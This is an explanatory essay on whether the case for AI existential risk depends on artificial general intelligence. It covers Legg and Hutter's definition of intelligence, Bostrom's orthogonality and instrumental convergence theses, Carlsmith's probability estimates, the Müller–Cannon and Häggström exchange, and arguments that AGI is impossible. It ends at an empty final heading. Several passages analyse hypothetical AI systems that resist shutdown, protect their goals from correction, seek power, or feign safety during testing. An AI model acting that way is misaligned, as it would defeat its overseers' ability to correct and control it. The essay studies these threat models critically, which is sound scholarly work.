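# Does the case for AI risk depend on artificial general intelligence, and are human organisations already generally intelligent?

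## What do "general intelligence" and "AI risk" mean here?

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence will do serious harm, from fraud and faulty medical advice to the end of human control over the future. Arguments about the worst outcomes usually begin with the claim that people could one day build a machine that matches or exceeds human intelligence in every area. Existing examples can make this claim seem less strange. A large company solves problems that any one of its employees could not solve alone, and it may do so for ends that few of them would have chosen. Crows and octopuses solve problems with brains quite unlike human ones. Whether such cases support the argument depends a good deal on which of several meanings of "intelligence" people have in mind.

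### Intelligence as success at goals

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected some seventy definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007). In a longer paper, *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they looked for what the definitions had in common. Most describe an individual who deals with an outside world, can succeed or fail there, and does not know everything about it in advance. Legg and Hutter summarised this as "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

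An agent here is anything that takes in information and acts, and an environment is whatever it acts on. An agent's intelligence is general if it works across a wide range of environments. Legg and Hutter use chess as an example. If the rules changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reworked it.

They then turned the sentence into a formula:

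$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

The symbols mean the following.

- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score, which Legg and Hutter call its universal intelligence.
- $\pi$ is the agent: a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- $\mu$ is one environment: a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and each next reward. A reward is a number that measures how well things are going, much like a treat for a dog in training. The goal comes in through the reward. If an environment pays out for checkmates, the goal in it is to win at chess.
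- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect to collect in environment $\mu$.
- $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the environment, namely the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it (its Kolmogorov complexity).
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight that the environment gets in the total. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
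- $\sum$ is the instruction to add up the results for every environment in $E$.

The agent's score is the sum of its performance in every computable environment, with simpler environments weighted more heavily. The weights can't all be equal, because equal positive weights on infinitely many environments would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter favoured simple environments because they wanted the measure to reward agents that follow Occam's razor, the principle that one should first try the simplest explanation that fits the facts. For example, someone who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 will say that 10 comes next. A fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but 58 would be wrong on an intelligence test.

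A toy calculation shows how strongly the weights favour breadth. Suppose that only two environments existed, a guessing game with a 2-bit description and a chess-like game with a 10-bit one. (Real descriptions would be much longer.) The weights are 1/4 and 1/1,024. A specialist that plays the chess-like game perfectly but earns nothing from guessing scores 1/1,024. An agent that earns half the available reward from guessing and nothing from the other game scores 1/8, or 128 times as much. Legg and Hutter similarly rank Deep Blue below a very basic learning program that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward and picks the best one nine times out of ten.

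The formula cannot give the exact score of any real agent, because no computer can calculate $K$. Its authors admit this, and they also do not know how well a human would score, since much of the brain specialises in processing input from the human senses. The weighting is also open to dispute. *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) contrasts the definition with a variant by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who defines intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments. This difference matters for AI risk because a machine would have to act in a complicated world to do damage, and $\Upsilon$ gives much of its weight to very simple environments.

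The definition offers a single scale for comparing very different things. Legg and Hutter wanted it to cover humans, dogs, flies and robots, so they left out the agent's internal workings. Consciousness and understanding count only so far as they change performance. Even an impossibly large table of ready-made answers would count as intelligent if it worked well enough in enough settings. On this view, lacking a brain does not disqualify a company or an insect colony.

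### Human yardsticks, and goals worth having

Many researchers prefer to measure machines against people. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the standard at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It draws ten areas from a standard psychological model of human abilities, including reasoning, working memory, vision and speed, and makes each worth 10% of the total. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, though newer models have since overtaken both. GPT-5's results were uneven, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing but zero for storing new long-term memories. Because the standard is the whole range of human abilities, high scores in a few areas cannot make up for that zero.

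Other definitions compare machines with humans at work instead of on tests. OpenAI's 2018 charter described artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In 2005, the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test", which measures progress by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines can do acceptably. A system could meet the test-based standard of Hendrycks and colleagues without meeting these work-based ones, because they expressly exclude specialised economic know-how and physical skills, which many jobs require, from their score.

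Long before these scores existed, Legg and Hutter objected to using human tests on machines. An examiner giving a person an IQ test can assume that the person can do more than answer IQ questions. That assumption may be false for a computer program, which could score well while being nearly useless at anything else. Hendrycks and colleagues try to solve this problem by testing many narrow abilities separately, so that strength in one cannot hide weakness in another. This helps more with machines than with companies, which have no reaction time or memory for films except through the people who work there.

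In everyday use, "intelligence" can also mean more than cleverness. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014) describes the common expectation that intelligence will bring wisdom and benevolence. Alfred Binet, who devised the first modern intelligence test in 1905, identified the basic faculty as judgement, or good sense. Legg and Hutter count this as a forerunner of their own definition, but "good sense" can equally well include knowing what is worth pursuing.

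In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) call intelligence a "thick" concept, the philosophers' term for one that both describes and evaluates, as health does. They also argue that every definition of human-level AI depends on some view of which goals are worthwhile. This criticism applies easily to OpenAI's charter, which leaves out unpaid work. It applies less well to Legg and Hutter's formula, in which a unit of reward counts the same whether it comes from curing malaria or counting sand, though favouring simple environments is still a choice.

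In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, deliberately leaving out any evaluative element. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any pain that will fall on a future Tuesday. Parfit thinks this man is irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but observes that the man could still be extremely good at getting what he wants. That skill is what matters to someone trying to predict what a system will do. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* goes further and uses "efficiency" or instrumental rationality instead of "intelligence", because the word has too many connotations.

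A tobacco company might keep its profits up for decades despite advertising bans, new taxes and a long fall in smoking in its home country. If intelligence means achieving goals in varied and changing circumstances, the company does well. It can't take the tests for a well-educated adult itself, and if an employee sat them on its behalf, the marks would measure the employee's ability. If intelligence includes choosing worthwhile goals, many people would say that the company fails outright.

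### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that can do roughly any cognitive task that people can do. Legg and Hutter define intelligence more abstractly, but *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which they co-wrote with others at Google DeepMind, still defines AGI by human ability, as a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. General intelligence is a broader notion, the ability to achieve goals across many tasks and settings, including unfamiliar ones. A system could have a good deal of general intelligence and still fall short of AGI.

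A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best human performance in nearly every cognitive domain. Programs such as AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go, do not qualify, because they excel in a single domain. Definitions differ on whom the system has to outperform. Bostrom discusses reasoning far beyond that of any human. Genewein and colleagues set a much higher standard: a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and that does the work perhaps ten times faster. A large corporation is at least a candidate for superintelligence if the comparison is with the best individual, but it is ruled out almost by definition if the comparison is with the best possible group of experts. People who agree on all the facts about corporations can therefore still disagree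 about whether corporations are superintelligent.

### From capable machines to catastrophe

Writers on AI risk worry most about existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. In their arguments, a common cause is misalignment, which is when a system pursues ends that conflict with what its makers, or people in general, want. To explain how misalignment could lead to catastrophe, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) write in *AGI Safety Literature Review* that if two agents share an environment, have conflicting goals and differ greatly in intelligence on Legg and Hutter's measure, the more intelligent one will typically get its way.

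The word "typically" matters here because Legg and Hutter's score is a total over all environments, whereas a conflict takes place in one. Deep Blue has a very low score but would still beat almost anyone at chess. High general intelligence makes an agent a dangerous opponent in most settings, but it does not determine who wins a particular contest, and an agent can be dangerous in one without it.

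Much of the rest of the argument relies on two claims by Bostrom. Both depend on the difference between a final goal, which an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal, which it pursues as a means to something else.

Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* is that almost any final goal could, in principle, go together with almost any degree of intelligence. For example, a very intelligent machine might care only about the decimals of pi or the number of grains of sand on a beach. The thesis is about which combinations are possible, and Bostrom adds that it does not imply that giving a machine a chosen goal is easy in practice. He also allows for some exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to have complicated motives, and an intelligent system with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Some philosophers dispute the thesis, especially those who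 think that a sufficiently rational mind would recognise moral truths and act on them.

His *instrumental convergence thesis* is that some means are useful for so many different final goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents are likely to seek them. He discusses five:

- survival, since an agent that no longer exists can rarely advance its goal;
- the protection of its present final goals from change;
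- better reasoning and more information;
- better technology;
- more resources.

A machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi would have reasons to act against people without being hostile to them. More computers would let it calculate more digits, people might switch it off, and they occupy matter and energy that it could use. According to Bostrom, it would cooperate only as long as cooperating produced more digits than not cooperating would.

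Bostrom qualifies this claim too. An agent may use more resources in expanding than it gains if it lacks efficient technology for gathering them or competes with others of similar power. An agent may also deliberately change its own final goals, for instance so that others can trust it to keep a bargain. These qualifications fit most companies and states fairly well, so their restraint does not by itself refute the thesis.

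### Evidence of possibility and evidence of divergence

People cite organisations and animals in this debate to support two separate conclusions. The first is that general intelligence can exist outside a single human mind, and support for it is called *evidence of possibility* here. The second is that intelligence can serve ends that people do not share, and support for it is called *evidence of divergence*. The two are easy to confuse because the same company can be an example of both, but they require different facts.

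To be evidence that general intelligence is possible, an animal or organisation must cope with many kinds of task, including some that are new to it. An organisation's ability must also belong to the whole and not merely to one gifted member. The goals of either are irrelevant, so a perfectly benevolent charity would be as good an example as a ruthless bank. Even the best organisation is limited evidence, though, because its parts are human minds. Its success shows that many minds together can do more than one, but not whether something with no human mind in it could do the same. Animals are more direct evidence on that question, although they can do a much smaller range of things.

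Evidence of divergence has to show that a system pursues an end with some skill and that this end conflicts with what people want. It does not have to show broad or human-level ability, but a bad result alone is not enough. If a factory poisons a river by accident, that shows carelessness. It is much better evidence of divergence if the factory keeps polluting because treatment is expensive, hides the pipe and fights every attempt at regulation, since it is then adapting to obstacles to pursue an end. Even then, it matters whose end it is. If the owners want the money and know about the river, some people share the end, and the case looks more like an ordinary conflict between people.

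Bostrom describes human minds as a small, tight cluster in the space of possible minds. Even an alien would probably have motives to do with food, injury or offspring, because it too would have evolved, but an artificial mind need not care about any of these. If he is right, the goals of human organisations and animals are a poor sample of the goals that machines might have. One clear case of divergent goals among these organisations and animals would show that intelligence does not guarantee shared goals, but we could not infer from it how often machines would diverge in this way, which depends on how people build and train them.

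## If general intelligence can be built, does danger follow?

### From human-level machines to superintelligence

The classic argument about what would come after human-level AI contains almost nothing about goals. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass anyone at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

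In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) sets the reasoning out as premises. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. His argument runs as follows.

1. There will be AI before long.
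2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Every line also applies only if nothing stops intelligent systems from using their ability to build other intelligent systems. A nuclear war or a decision not to go ahead could stop them.

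Someone could accept that people will build AGI, and therefore that there will be AI, but still reject the rest of the argument. Whether AI leads to AI+ depends on how people build the AI. Chalmers expects them to use a method they can improve, since engineers can usually improve a program or a learning algorithm. But some methods can't be improved to produce greater intelligence. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but practice at conceiving them doesn't make them more intelligent. Simulating a brain neuron by neuron has a similar limit, because a more accurate simulation would be no more intelligent than the brain it copies.

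Getting from AI+ to AI++ depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose that intelligence has a numerical scale and that people build a machine 10% above their own level. If every machine can build another 10% better than itself, the 49th machine will be over 100 times as intelligent as those people, since $1.1^{49} \approx 107$. Chalmers also describes how this could fail. The gains might halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on. The machines would then never get more than about 21% above the human level. Both series begin with the same machine, so no one could tell from the arrival of AI+ which series was under way.

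Researchers still disagree about this. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write that the world is arguably already in the early stages of such a feedback loop, given how much AI engineering now relies on AI coding agents. They also cite *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025), by the philosopher David Thorstad, which they say may be among the strongest arguments against the idea.

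Chalmers also gives a version of the argument that doesn't require general intelligence. It needs only some ability that makes systems better at building systems with more of that ability, and whose growth also improves other important abilities. Programming might be like this, and better programmers might build systems that are also better at scientific reasoning. In principle, the process could even begin below the human level. Which other abilities would improve is an open question. Chalmers finds the idea more plausible for the capacity to do science than for the capacity for happiness, and he suggests that wisdom might not keep up with calculation.

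### Goals, power and the chance to correct mistakes

Chalmers concludes only that there will be superintelligence. He lists both a cure for all known diseases and an end to the human race among the possible consequences, and his premises don't favour either. Good had noticed this gap. His sentence about the last invention adds the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Chalmers's quotation stops just before these words, but the philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) quote them in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*.

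An argument for catastrophe therefore has to add four premises to Good's. The machine must pursue goals, those goals must conflict with what people want, the machine must be able to gain enough power to achieve them, and people must fail to correct the problem in time. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) sets out these premises and assigns a probability to each. Carlsmith was then working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds research on AI risk.

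Carlsmith does not start from AGI. He starts from systems with three properties.

- *Advanced capability*: they outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, or business, military and political strategy.
- *Agentic planning*: they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
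- *Strategic awareness*: their models are good enough to show what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the real world.

He calls these APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". AlphaGo plans its moves but models only the board, so it lacks strategic awareness. A strategically aware planner could predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it tried to stop people from switching it off.

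APS systems and AGI overlap but are not the same. A group of specialised programs could qualify as an APS system even if it were very bad at many ordinary human tasks. An AGI that only matched the median human at everything would not qualify, because it would not beat the best humans at anything. Carlsmith says that a system does not have to be AGI, human-level or superintelligent for its pursuit of power to be worth taking seriously. He admits that his threshold is low and that some systems that meet it might not be very threatening, even in large numbers.

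Instrumental convergence gives such systems a reason to seek power. Carlsmith contrasts this danger with ordinary accidents such as nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not resist the cleanup. A capable system that wanted to keep its power would work against the people trying to contain it, so they could not count on repairing the damage afterwards.

Carlsmith's argument has six premises, all about the period before 2070. Each probability in the table assumes that the premises above it are true. The last two columns show the running product of these probabilities, first with Carlsmith's own figure for feasibility and then with feasibility set to 1.

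| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Product so far | Product so far if feasibility is certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility: people can build APS systems at an acceptable cost | 65% | 65% | 100% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 80% |
| Difficulty: safe APS systems are much harder to build than ones that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% | 32% |
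| Harm: some systems in use do seek power in this way, and together do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 20.8% |
| Disempowerment: the problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| Catastrophe: this loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 7.9% |

The result is about 5%, or about 8% for someone certain that APS systems will be feasible by 2070. In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note saying that his overall estimate had risen to more than 10%, but he did not publish new figures for the separate premises. If his figure for feasibility had stayed at 65%, an overall risk of 10% would become about 15% for someone certain of feasibility.

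Certainty that the machines will be feasible therefore raises the estimated risk by about half. Certainty that safe systems are difficult to build would raise it more, from the original 5.1% to 12.8%, and certainty that the harm would grow into disempowerment would have the same effect. Most of Carlsmith's doubt concerns what happens after the machines become possible. On his 2021 numbers, someone certain that they will be feasible should still see about a 92% chance of avoiding this particular route to catastrophe before 2070.

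His reasons for the individual figures show where people could disagree. He thinks the incentives to build such systems will be strong because planning and awareness seem useful for so many tasks. He uses "incentive" broadly. If people want tables and the only tables anyone can make are flammable, he counts that as an incentive to make flammable tables. Companies might similarly build systems that plan strategically without wanting strategic planning for its own sake. But they might also find that collections of narrow tools work just as well.

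The 40% for difficulty reflects considerations on both sides. Developers choose systems that score well on some measure of behaviour, without directly controlling or fully understanding their objectives, so hidden problems are likely. Yet a system only has to behave well in the situations it meets, and Carlsmith thinks that training hard against visible misbehaviour might help a great deal. A system could also pass its tests by pretending to be safe, but only in rather special circumstances. For example, it must care about what happens after the tests, and its makers must fail to notice. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) lists one such requirement separately, namely that some systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use.

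Carlsmith also sees a large gap between a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and the permanent defeat of humanity. Early disasters could lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements. Nuclear accidents led some countries to cut back on nuclear power, and ethical objections have kept people from cloning humans. These safeguards might fail if AI improved very quickly, if cautious developers lost business to reckless ones, or if systems behaved well for years and turned on people only when they were more likely to succeed. The researcher Katja Grace challenges the step from damage to permanent defeat by comparing AI with corporations, which are far more powerful than individuals but have not taken over.

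Carlsmith often says that these numbers are rough. Low and high guesses for each premise gave him totals from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. Long chains of premises also tend to push a total down, because people hesitate to give any single premise a very high probability. To check for this, he shortened the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. The total was again about 5%, or 7% if feasibility is treated as certain, but he concedes that this was a weak test, since he already had the longer version in mind. The other probabilities might also change if APS systems became feasible decades before 2070, because there would be more time for things to go wrong and for people to learn from small failures.

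### Ways for humanity to survive

Carlsmith asks how likely one particular path to disaster is. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, instead ask how humanity might survive. Their argument has only two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. They define "extremely powerful" as having whatever capabilities it takes to threaten humanity's survival, so AGI is not part of the definition. They argue that systems of roughly human-level intelligence could be enough to pose this threat.

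Anyone who expects humanity to survive must think that at least one of the premises is false. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways a premise could be false, and later accepted a fifth, proposed by the philosopher Leonard Dung.

| Survival story | What saves humanity | Does extremely powerful AI arrive? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | The science proves too hard | No | AI is improving fast and attracts a great deal of money and talent |
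| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | No | Every country has to agree, though each could gain by breaking the ban |
| Alignment | The goals of the AI systems keep them from destroying humanity | Yes | Scarce resources and human attempts at control give the systems reasons for conflict |
| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | Yes | Ever more powerful systems need ever more reliable safeguards |
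| Many AIs | Systems with acceptable goals restrain the others | Yes | The others may be stronger, or may destroy humanity anyway |

Multiplying the chances that each story fails, given that the earlier ones have failed, gives an estimate of the chance of disaster. If, for illustration, each of the original four has an even chance of working, the chance that they all fail is one in sixteen, or about 6%. Granting that extremely powerful AI will arrive rules out both plateaus and raises the chance of disaster to one in four. For alignment and oversight alone to bring it down to 1%, each would need a 90% chance of working, and oversight would need to be that reliable in the cases where alignment had already failed. That last condition is demanding, because a system deceptive enough to hide bad goals from its makers might also hide them from its supervisors.

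Dung also objected that a list of survival stories may be incomplete, and that every missing story makes the estimate of disaster too high. In a reply to their critics, Cappelen and colleagues agreed that their method gives an upper bound, but doubted that it is much too high. They compared it to estimating whether a friend will come to a party. You might consider illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter. Something else could keep the friend away, but it probably won't.

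Carlsmith's method errs in the opposite direction. He calls his estimates lower bounds, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of his premises were false. For example, a system that fell short of his definition might seek power anyway. But we cannot assume that the true figure lies between the two methods' estimates, because they measure different things. Cappelen and colleagues look ahead a few thousand years, not just to 2070 as Carlsmith does. They also do not count it as doom if AI systems take political control but leave people considerable personal freedom, which Carlsmith might well count as disempowerment.

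In the same reply, Cappelen and colleagues concede some ground on instrumental convergence. An AI system could want power without wanting it enough to wipe out humanity, and they accept that the exact force of the convergence argument is still under investigation. They think the argument would be stronger in a hostile environment. If people kept destroying AI systems to replace them with newer models, took the products of their work and frustrated most of their goals, a desire to survive would be more likely to end in catastrophe. Part of the danger would then come from how people treated the systems, so knowing how intelligent the systems were would not be enough to predict it.

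### Does the argument use "intelligence" in two senses?

Müller and Cannon criticise a shorter version of the case for AI risk. In their reconstruction, the first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk. They accept both premises on a charitable reading, but argue that "intelligence" has to mean something different in each for both to be true. The argument would then be invalid, like inferring from "banks hold money" and "the river has two banks" that there is money beside the river.

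They say that the premise about superintelligence uses "intelligence" to mean *general intelligence* of the human kind, but much more of it, while the orthogonality thesis uses it to mean *instrumental intelligence*, or skill at finding the means to a given goal. They then try to repair the argument by using one sense throughout.

If intelligence is meant in the general sense, orthogonality becomes doubtful. People can think about their goals and change them, sometimes for ethical reasons. Someone brought up to believe that life is about counting grains of sand could change their mind, and Müller and Cannon see no reason why a mind far more capable than ours could not do the same.

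If intelligence is meant in the instrumental sense, it is unclear why the machine would be dangerous. AlphaGo is harmless because it deals only with the game. A dangerous Go program would have to realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, that more power would improve its chances, and perhaps that killing everyone would improve them further. But a program that can think about such things should also be able to think that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to assume that it could have the earlier thoughts but not this one.

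They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who must keep deciding what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. In their view, only an AI like the general could threaten humanity, but such an AI could also question its own aims. They conclude that nobody has yet given a sound argument for existential risk from superintelligent AI. They do not conclude that AI is safe, since very capable instrumental AI could still do great damage if people designed or used it badly.

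The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A superintelligent machine could reflect on its goals, but it would need some standard for comparing them. Suppose its goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and it considers whether to protect ecosystems instead. It still has the paperclip goal while it decides, so it judges each option by how many paperclips would result. It will nearly always conclude that it should keep its current goal.

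Häggström allows for exceptions. A more powerful machine might threaten to destroy every paperclip it found unless the paperclip maker adopted conservation as its goal, and promise 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it did. The paperclip maker would then change its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

He answers the charge of arbitrariness by distinguishing two meanings of "accessible", being able to consider a proposition and coming to accept it. A superintelligent Go program could consider the proposition that killing everyone is bad, just as people can, but it would not necessarily accept it. Greater intelligence makes a mind less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. If "bad" means "bad for winning at Go", then it is also false that killing everyone is bad even when it makes no difference to the number of games won, and a very intelligent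 program would reject that claim.

Moral realism is the view that some things are bad whatever anyone wants. If it is true, a superintelligent machine might discover that its goal was wrong, but this would remove the danger only if the machine also cared about the discovery. Häggström leaves open whether moral realism is true, but he does not think that it defeats the argument for AI risk.

Häggström successfully answers the charge of invalidity. Both premises can use "intelligence" in the same sense, because a machine could, without contradiction, understand ethics very well and be unmoved by it. Similarly, a historian can understand why people once held trials by ordeal without wanting to hold one. Müller and Cannon are right that a dangerous machine would need a broad understanding of the world, which would probably include an understanding of ethics, but they do not show that this understanding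 would change the machine's goals.

Häggström's argument for stable goals is less secure, because it assumes that the machine already has a single, definite final goal by which to judge the alternatives. He thinks people change their aims partly because they are unclear about what their final goals are, if they have any. A machine trained without directly specified objectives might be similarly unclear about its goals, in which case Müller and Cannon's comparison with human beings would be a good one. Even so, a machine that revised its goals would not necessarily become safer. Müller and Cannon mention that a superintelligent being might be persuaded by some existing arguments that human extinction is the ethically best outcome, though they do not advocate this position.

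Häggström's paperclip maker, like the orthogonality thesis, is about what is possible, but the size of the risk depends on what is likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* distinguishes the thesis from the much stronger claim that high intelligence is almost equally likely to come with any motivation. The paperclip maker does not support that stronger claim.

The objection largely doesn't apply to Carlsmith's argument, because he lists the abilities he means and says that very little depends on the word "intelligence". Someone persuaded by Müller and Cannon could still use his table but lower the figure for the difficulty of building safe systems, reasoning that capable machines would tend to correct their own bad goals. Lowering that figure from 40% to 20% would halve his 2021 estimate, from 5.1% to 2.6%.

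## Could artificial general intelligence be impossible?

Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that strategically aware planning systems would be feasible by 2070. Some critics would put the probability of AGI at zero for any date. If they are right, the arguments of Good and Chalmers fail at the first step, because there will never be a human-level machine to design a better one. But people who call AGI impossible may mean several different things, some of which are not reassuring about AI risk.

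| Claim | What it means | Effect on the case for AI risk, if true |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible in principle | No computer could have general intelligence, however large or fast it was | Defeats every argument that needs AGI |
| Computationally intractable | A suitable program could exist, but finding it would take more time or data than anyone will ever have | Defeats the same arguments in practice, if it rules out every route to AGI |
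| Out of reach of present methods | AGI needs a discovery that nobody has made yet | Delays the danger |
| Ill-defined | "General intelligence" does not name any definite property | Neither defeats nor delays it, since a system can do the same things whatever people call it |

Even a proof that AGI is impossible would not refute Carlsmith's argument, which only requires systems that beat the best humans at some tasks that confer power. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, likewise argues that a system would not need every human ability to be dangerous. He argues that matching the best human AI researchers would be enough, because hundreds of thousands of copies could then work on improving AI without a break.

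### The brain as an existence proof

The usual reason for thinking that AGI is possible is that humans already have general intelligence. Conscious Entities' *Why no AGI?* (2015) gives the argument that if the brain does it, it seems natural that a machine could too. The only assumption is that intelligence comes from physical processes. If some arrangement of matter produces it, people might one day learn to make another that does. Some people also cite companies and states as existence proofs.

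This version proves rather little, because the "machine" could be living tissue grown in a laboratory. The argument needs a premise about computation to reach a conclusion about digital computers. The physicist David Deutsch supplies one in an essay on the Oxford Martin School website. He relies on the universality of computation, which holds that a computer program can in principle emulate anything the laws of physics make an object do, in as much detail as one likes. The brain is a physical object, so some program could emulate it.

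Deutsch's argument applies even if the brain is not a computer, because a computer can simulate things that don't compute. Weather services simulate storms, for example. A simulated mathematician's proof would still be a proof, even if the philosopher John Searle and others are right that a program that imitated understanding would not really understand. Bengio calls the question of "true" intelligence a distraction in this debate, because the risk depends on what a system can achieve.

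The existence proof would fail if the brain did something that no program could reproduce. The physicist Roger Penrose thinks it does. He argues from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which limits what any formal system of mathematics can prove, that mathematicians have insights no computation could produce. His argument requires the brain to depend on physics that computers cannot simulate, and nobody has found such physics there.

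Another weakness is that "in principle" allows unlimited time and memory. Built In's *Is the Human Brain a Computer?* describes an objection along these lines. A planet follows its orbit and a soap bubble minimises its surface area without calculating anything. If the brain similarly produces intelligence without computing it, then its existence doesn't show how much computing a machine would need. The article rejects the objection, partly because there is no agreed definition of computation. The objection does weaken the inference from the brain's small size and low energy use to the conclusion that AGI must need little computing. It does not show that AGI would need a lot, because a process that involves no computation can still be easy to calculate, as planetary orbits are.

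### Landgrebe and Smith's argument

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith accept that the brain obeys the laws of physics but deny that anyone could capture its workings in mathematics. Their argument, slightly simplified, has five premises.

1. An AGI must have intelligence at least comparable to that of human beings.
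2. The only way to engineer such a thing is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. To emulate a system, people need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
6. Therefore, AGI is impossible.

The weather and the stock market are complex systems in this sense. Their parts change and take on new functions, their boundaries with their surroundings shift, a constant supply of energy keeps them from settling down, and tiny initial differences can grow large. Landgrebe and Smith say that existing mathematics cannot predict such systems accurately, and that a bigger computer would not help because computers can only run mathematical models. They compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine and think that engineers will never match even a crow's general abilities.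 The core argument is the same in the second edition (2025). Walid Saba (2022), in a review also called *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, describes the argument as perhaps the strongest ever made against AGI.

The philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, replies that copying a particular brain is different from building something of the same type. Meteorologists may never be able to predict the exact minute a particular hurricane will reach land, but they can build models that behave as hurricanes generally do. Similarly, someone who wants to live forever as a computer program may need an accurate copy of their own brain, but an engineer who wants an AGI needs only a system with human-level intelligence, which may not resemble any actual person.

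Landgrebe and Smith also argue that people cope with complex surroundings, and that a machine could not do so without accurate models of those surroundings. Simon doubts that people cope as well as this suggests. Individuals can't reliably foresee a stock market crash, and their best tools for dealing with hurricanes are flawed computer models. If people can manage with rough approximations, machines could too. Computers can also produce complexity. In Conway's Game of Life, simple rules that switch the cells of a grid on and off create very complicated patterns. Simon thinks that neural networks also show several features of complex systems during training.

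William Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that Landgrebe and Smith survey the known kinds of mathematical model and find none good enough, but never prove that there could be no others. They themselves often write of "existing" mathematics. The complex-systems textbook they rely on even says that such systems are algorithmic and not incomprehensible.

Rapaport also asks why an AGI would need perfect predictions. A self-driving car, for example, does not need a mathematical guarantee that it will never crash. People could reasonably call it safer than a human driver if it had fewer serious accidents, even if a few were of a kind that human drivers never have.

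The argument fails mainly because of premise 2. Emulating a brain would be one way to get human-level intelligence, but the argument works only if there is no other way. In other chapters, Landgrebe and Smith reject the alternatives, largely because they think machines cannot model complex systems accurately. But Simon and Rapaport have given good reasons to doubt that accurate models are necessary. The comparison with perpetual motion doesn't help much either, because physics rules out every perpetual motion machine, natural or artificial, while general intelligence already exists in humans.

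### An intractability proof and its flaw

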